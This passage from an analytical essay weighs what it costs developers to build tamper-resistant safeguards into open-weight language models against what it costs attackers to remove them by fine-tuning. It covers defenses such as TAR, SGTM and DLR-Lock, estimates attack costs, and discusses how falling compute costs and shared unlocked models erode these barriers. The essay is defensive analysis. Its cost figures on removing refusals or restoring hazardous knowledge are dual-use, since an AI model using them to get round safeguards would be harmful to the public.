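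Defenses that take more compute to train may also get less scrutiny. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and Kuo and colleagues could only test versions trained with a small fraction of the original compute. If the compute required deters people from testing a defense, its A will stay overestimated for longer than that of a defense that needs less compute.

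The compute spent restoring the model's quality is the easiest part of D to leave out, and DLR-Lock shows how much that omission can change the ratio between attacker and defender compute. The rows below all use 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the attacker's rebuilding and vary only how long the developer keeps repairing the locked model.

| D in FLOPs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (original model: 21.5) | D/A |
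|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 26.9 | 0.5 |
| 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 23.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 21.5 | 1.6 |

A developer willing to publish a worse model can report a ratio three times as good. TAR's $450 likewise excludes its 13-point loss and the larger losses in mathematics and programming. Nobody knows how much repairing them would cost or whether the safeguard would survive the repair. SGTM is the only row where D is measured by the loss of quality.

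The models in the table are all small stand-ins for larger ones, with at most 8 billion parameters. The two defenses that take serious effort to defeat were tested on models with 254 million and 0.6 billion parameters. For SGTM, the ratio at 8 billion parameters could be anywhere from 1.4 to about 4,100, depending on whether the attack compute grows with the training run or stays fixed. Nobody has tried to rebuild the layers of a DLR-Lock model that large.

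The simulated attackers nearly always get their training data free, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction by understating attacker cost. If the data for attacking the blocklist filter cost tens of thousands of dollars, as O'Brien and colleagues guess, that would be hundreds of times the attacker's compute bill for even the longest attack. Including it would lower D/A more than any recorded change in defensive spending.

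## What ratio would make the spending worthwhile

The defender-to-attacker ratio (D/A) measures how efficiently a developer spent money on a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard costs enough to remove to matter. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove, and another spends 50 cents on one that costs $50 to remove. Their ratios are 100 and 0.01, so the second safeguard is ten thousand times better by this measure. But it would stop almost nobody, while the first would stop everyone with less than $100,000 to spend.

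A safeguard is worth paying for if:

- A is more than the relevant attackers can spend;
- D is less than the harm the safeguard prevents;
- the loss of quality is small enough for users to accept.

The last two conditions fit into one inequality:

- (p₀ − p₁) × H > D + Q

H is the cost of the harm, p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities without and with the safeguard, and Q is what the loss of quality costs users. If H is $1 billion and D is $57,000, the safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the probability of harm by about six in 100,000 and the model stays as useful as before. For a harm that large, D is seldom too high to justify, but Q can easily be larger than D. If a model is worth $100 million a year to its users and the safeguard makes it 1 percent less useful, Q is $1 million a year.

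A cheap safeguard can still be a waste. If A is $50, anyone planning serious harm will pay it, so p₁ nearly equals p₀ and the left side of the inequality is close to zero.

The ratio becomes useful again once the developer has decided how high the barrier must be:

- highest acceptable D/A = most the developer will spend / A needed to stop the attacker

A developer willing to spend $1 million to keep out attackers who have $10,000 can accept a defender-to-attacker cost ratio of up to 100. A developer who has $57,000 and wants recovery to cost attackers $1 million needs a ratio of 0.057 or less.

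### One recovery can serve everyone

The developer pays D once per release. What attackers pay in total depends on whether they can share the result. For n attackers:

- each has to repeat the attack: total cost = n × A
- one publishes the altered weights: total cost ≈ A

With 10,000 attackers and an A of $50, the total cost is $500,000 if every attacker has to repeat the work, and $50 if the first attacker shares the result. Having to spend $50 each would put off many casual users, but they won't be put off by a one-time cost that the first attacker has already covered, since they only need to download the result.

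Because an unlocked model can be shared, a safeguard also has to withstand every attempt. If 100 groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of unlocking a model and publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The relevant attacker budget is therefore that of the richest person willing to unlock the model and give it away, who may intend no harm and simply dislike models that refuse requests.

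This has already happened with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, so a developer can't count on takedowns to make each attacker start again.

Models with restored weapons knowledge may be shared less freely than models with their refusals removed. Fewer hobbyists have a reason to restore that knowledge, and a group planning an attack has a reason to keep its model secret. If groups don't share their models, each has to spend A itself, so a given safeguard does more good. But a developer can't tell in advance whether the first group to succeed will publish its model.

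Some attacks are harder to share. Someone who puts hazardous papers into the prompt of a filtered model has to find suitable papers for each new question. Under DLR-Lock, the method of Sakamoto and colleagues, fine-tuning takes extra resources for each new task until somebody shares a copy with rebuilt layers. Companies that serve a model over the internet are in a better position, because each user has to get around the safeguards separately and the company can patch the safeguards in the meantime.

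### The ceiling on recovery compute

The cost of a substitute, meaning another model without the safeguard, limits what any defense can achieve:

- effective barrier = the smaller of (cost of removing the safeguard, cost of a substitute)

The substitute only has to match the protected model in the abilities the attacker needs. An attacker who wants help with virology could use a model that is good at virology but writes poor poetry and works in only one language. The ceiling may therefore be well below the compute needed to train the whole model again. If a comparable open-weight model already lacks the safeguard, the ceiling is zero and all of D is wasted.

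The value of a safeguard depends on what other developers do. A company whose model is well ahead of other open-weight models in a dangerous subject benefits most from protecting it, until someone releases an unprotected model that is about as good. A company that is catching up gains almost nothing. If every developer protected its models, the most compute a safeguard could force an attacker to use would rise to the amount needed to train or distill a new model, but a single developer who declined could bring it back to zero.

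### A model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train

Training a model with 33 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Suppose the developer uses another 1 percent of that compute to add a defense, and an attacker uses 0.05 percent of it to remove the defense.

- D = 3 × 10²² FLOPs
- A = 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs
- D/A = 20

Converting these to dollars requires a price and a speed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that Nvidia H100s rented for $2.74 per hour in mid-October 2026, based on an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Some providers charge more, such as the cloud company Nebius, which raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

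A large, well-run job can realistically reach 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per H100. O'Brien and colleagues reached that speed in pretraining, not counting repeated calculations.

| | GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 2.08 million | $5.7 million | $7.4 million | $9.4 million |
| Defense, 1% | 20,800 | $57,000 | $74,000 | $94,000 |
| Attack, 0.05% | 1,040 | $2,900 | $3,700 | $4,700 |
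| Recovery fraction for a $1 million barrier | | 17.5% | 13.6% | 10.7% |

The attack costs a few thousand dollars at any of these prices. That would discourage a curious teenager, but a small company, a criminal group or a few enthusiasts pooling their money could afford it. To raise the cost to a million dollars at the transaction price, the developer would need a recovery fraction of nearly 20 percent, which means an attacker would have to fine-tune on about 2.6 trillion tokens.

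No published defense comes close to the ratio needed. The highest measured recovery fraction is SGTM's 3.6 percent, on a model less than a hundredth of this size. If that fraction held for the larger model, recovery would cost an attacker about $205,000. At the 1.5 percent estimated for rebuilding DLR-Lock's layers, it would cost $86,000.

Spending more on the same defense wouldn't solve the problem either. If A rose in proportion to D, the ratio would stay at 20, and making an attacker spend $1 million would cost the developer $20 million, about three and a half times as much as training the model.

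Even $2,900 may overstate the attacker's cost. An attack that takes 0.05 percent of this model's training compute uses 7.5 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If 305 million tokens were enough to attack this larger model too, the attack would cost only about $115 and D/A would be about 490. On the other hand, an attacker with badly tuned software might get only 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second from each GPU. The 0.05 percent attack would then cost $11,000, and a recovery fraction of 4.4 percent would be enough to raise the cost to $1 million.

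### Whose budget to plan for

Researchers have seldom said which attackers they mean to stop. Representation Noising's tests used a single pass over 10,000 examples. In an online exchange about the paper, a commenter called that budget tiny compared with pretraining and proposed two others. The commenter said the open-source community could spend at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, trying to unlock a model. For China or a large terrorist group, the commenter suggested 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch, and saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for anyone that well funded.

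The table applies those budgets, and a smaller one of $10,000, to the example model at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The last column assumes the developer spends 1 percent of training cost, or $57,000.

| Attacker's budget | Recovery fraction needed | Highest acceptable D/A |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.18% | 5.7 |
| 1% of training ($57,000) | 1% | 1 |
| 10% of training ($570,000) | 10% | 0.1 |
| $1 million | 17.5% | 0.057 |

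For the example model, the proposed budgets oddly give hobbyists more to spend than a state. The percentages make more sense for a frontier model. If training cost $1 billion, 1 to 10 percent would be $10 million to $100 million. A state's budget doesn't depend on the model's training cost, so a state could pay the $5.7 million and train the example model itself.

A larger training budget also makes a fixed barrier easier to afford. For the billion-dollar model, 1 percent is $10 million, so the developer could accept a ratio of 10 and still impose a $1 million cost on the attacker. That is only 0.1 percent of training compute, which is within the range that some published defenses have reached on much smaller models.

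The value of a safeguard also depends on how much the rest of the attacker's plan costs. Suppose that producing a biological weapon requires at least $200,000 of laboratory work, an invented figure. A safeguard that costs $2,900 to remove then stops only groups with between $200,000 and $202,900 to spend, because poorer groups could not afford the laboratory work anyway and richer ones can pay for both. The same $2,900 could matter more for fraud or harassment, where the rest of the plan costs little, but attackers can also share an unlocked model more readily for those uses.

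A researcher who had worked on Representation Noising accepted most of the criticism, agreeing that the tests had been "baby" sized and that this kind of defense would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch. The researcher still thought it valuable to stop everyone with a smaller budget, a group that might one day include most people. Training a leading model might cost billions of dollars, and governments might track large computing clusters closely enough to notice anyone attempting it. Attackers could then no longer train a substitute in secret, so a defense that raised A close to the compute needed to train a model from scratch would be very valuable.

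That reply depends on defenses much stronger than today's. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. They suggest that running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining, might help, but say that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits.

### How falling costs wear a barrier down

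A barrier that is high enough on the day of release may not stay that way. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of g each year, a barrier M times as high as the attacker's budget lasts for:

- years = ln M / ln g

The best-known component of g is algorithmic progress, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate it from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first put all the models on one scale of capability, C, and then relate it to training compute, F:

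- C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168, using three families of Llama models in which the training recipe is constant but the compute varies. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year.

- yearly reduction in compute = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a barrier that costs 100 times an attacker's budget to break lasts about two and a half years. If breaking it costs $1 million in December 2026, an attacker with $10,000 could afford to do so by mid-2029.

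The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the yearly reduction factor, k, is uncertain. The Llama 2 models give a k of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a k of 20, within a full range of 1 to 50. The barrier never erodes if k is 1 and lasts 14 months if k is 50.

#### Training from scratch and removing a safeguard

Algorithmic progress most directly lowers the ceiling, because it reduces the cost of training a substitute from scratch. The table shows how this would affect the example model, which costs $5.7 million to train at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

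| Yearly fall in cost | A hundredfold barrier lasts | Training a substitute costs less than $1 million after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (cheaper hardware only) | 13.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 4.2 times (hardware and threefold algorithmic progress) | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 50 times (top of their range) | 1.2 years | 5 months |

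At the sixfold rate, no safeguard on this model could keep an attacker's cost above $1 million for more than a year, however much the developer spent. After three years a substitute would cost about $26,000, and a little over a year later it would cost no more than the $2,900 attack does now.

The effect on fine-tuning is harder to predict. Someone attacking a published model has to start from its architecture and weights, so improvements that work only in a new model don't help. Better training data for general subjects may not help much either. For lack of data, Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale, but they mention that progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOPs than at 10²¹. The example attack uses 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the compute it needs could fall more slowly than the compute needed for a substitute.

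Attacks on a particular defense can also improve much faster than algorithms in general. The 1,000-step attacks that first broke TAR cost at least $3.70, and within about two years another team had one that cost 2 cents. That is a 185-fold reduction, while algorithms that improve sixfold a year would have cut the cost 36-fold. Part of the reduction came from training on short exam questions instead of longer texts, and such a large drop is unlikely to happen again. Still, it shows that a single new attack can use up a safety margin that was supposed to last for years.

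Hardware is the slowest of these trends, and it doesn't always move in the attacker's favor. Nebius's October increase made renting its H100s 17 percent more expensive, which raised the cost to its customers of overcoming a barrier measured in GPU-hours. By late November the market seemed to be turning, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Changes of this size make little difference next to a sixfold yearly gain.

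#### Can larger models keep ahead?

A June 2026 argument for treating tamper resistance as a losing race multiplies 1.4-fold yearly progress in hardware by threefold yearly progress in algorithms, which gives 4.2-fold progress a year. At that rate, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to break on the day of release to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improved, $27,000 would be enough.

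The same argument then asks whether larger models could close the gap. It assumes that the cost of removing a safeguard follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

- A = A₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

This k is a different number from the one in the capability formula, and it is 1 if the attack takes the same number of tokens at every size. Starting from $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly the most that the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could have cost, k would need to be at least:

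| Model size | Cheaper hardware only | Hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |

In Glarou and Jaggi's small medical models, k was about 1 with document filtering alone and about 1.8 with suppression added. A k of 1.8 appears to be just enough for the largest model in the table.

However, their starting point was far below $200, at 11 cents to restore the suppressed model with 1 billion parameters. If k stayed at about 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, restoring a model of that size would cost around $10,000 today and about $140 three years later. Larger models may also learn more from each example and work out missing facts from related ones, which would lower k.

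### What friction and delay are worth

Even under the pessimistic argument, safeguards can provide time to build other protections, such as better screening of DNA orders. A delay can be worth paying for even with no prospect of permanent protection. If misuse of an unprotected model would cause an average of $2 million of harm a year (an invented figure), postponing it by six months would be worth $1 million, many times the $57,000 that the example defense costs.

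Compute accounts for very little of this delay. The example attack takes 1,040 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours on 64 GPUs. Most of the delay is the time someone needs to work out an attack, collect the data and decide that it is worth the money. AI agents can shorten the engineering, and the delay ends for everyone once a working copy is online.

The need for data may remain a barrier for longer than the need for compute. O'Brien and colleagues guessed that attack data would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is several times the compute bill in the example, and algorithmic progress doesn't directly reduce the cost of data. A defense that forces attackers to find rare text could therefore delay them more than one that makes them run more steps, at least until somebody publishes a dataset.

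A developer can also gain time by holding back the weights. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a small group uses the model before its full release while the developer watches for unexpected uses and improves the safeguards. During that stage the developer can still correct a mistake or withdraw the model. Six months of restricted access gives a more dependable delay than a safeguard that might fail in the first week, but everyone else has to wait for the model. A developer considering a tamper-resistant safeguard should weigh the spending it requires and any loss of model quality against the drawbacks of that wait.
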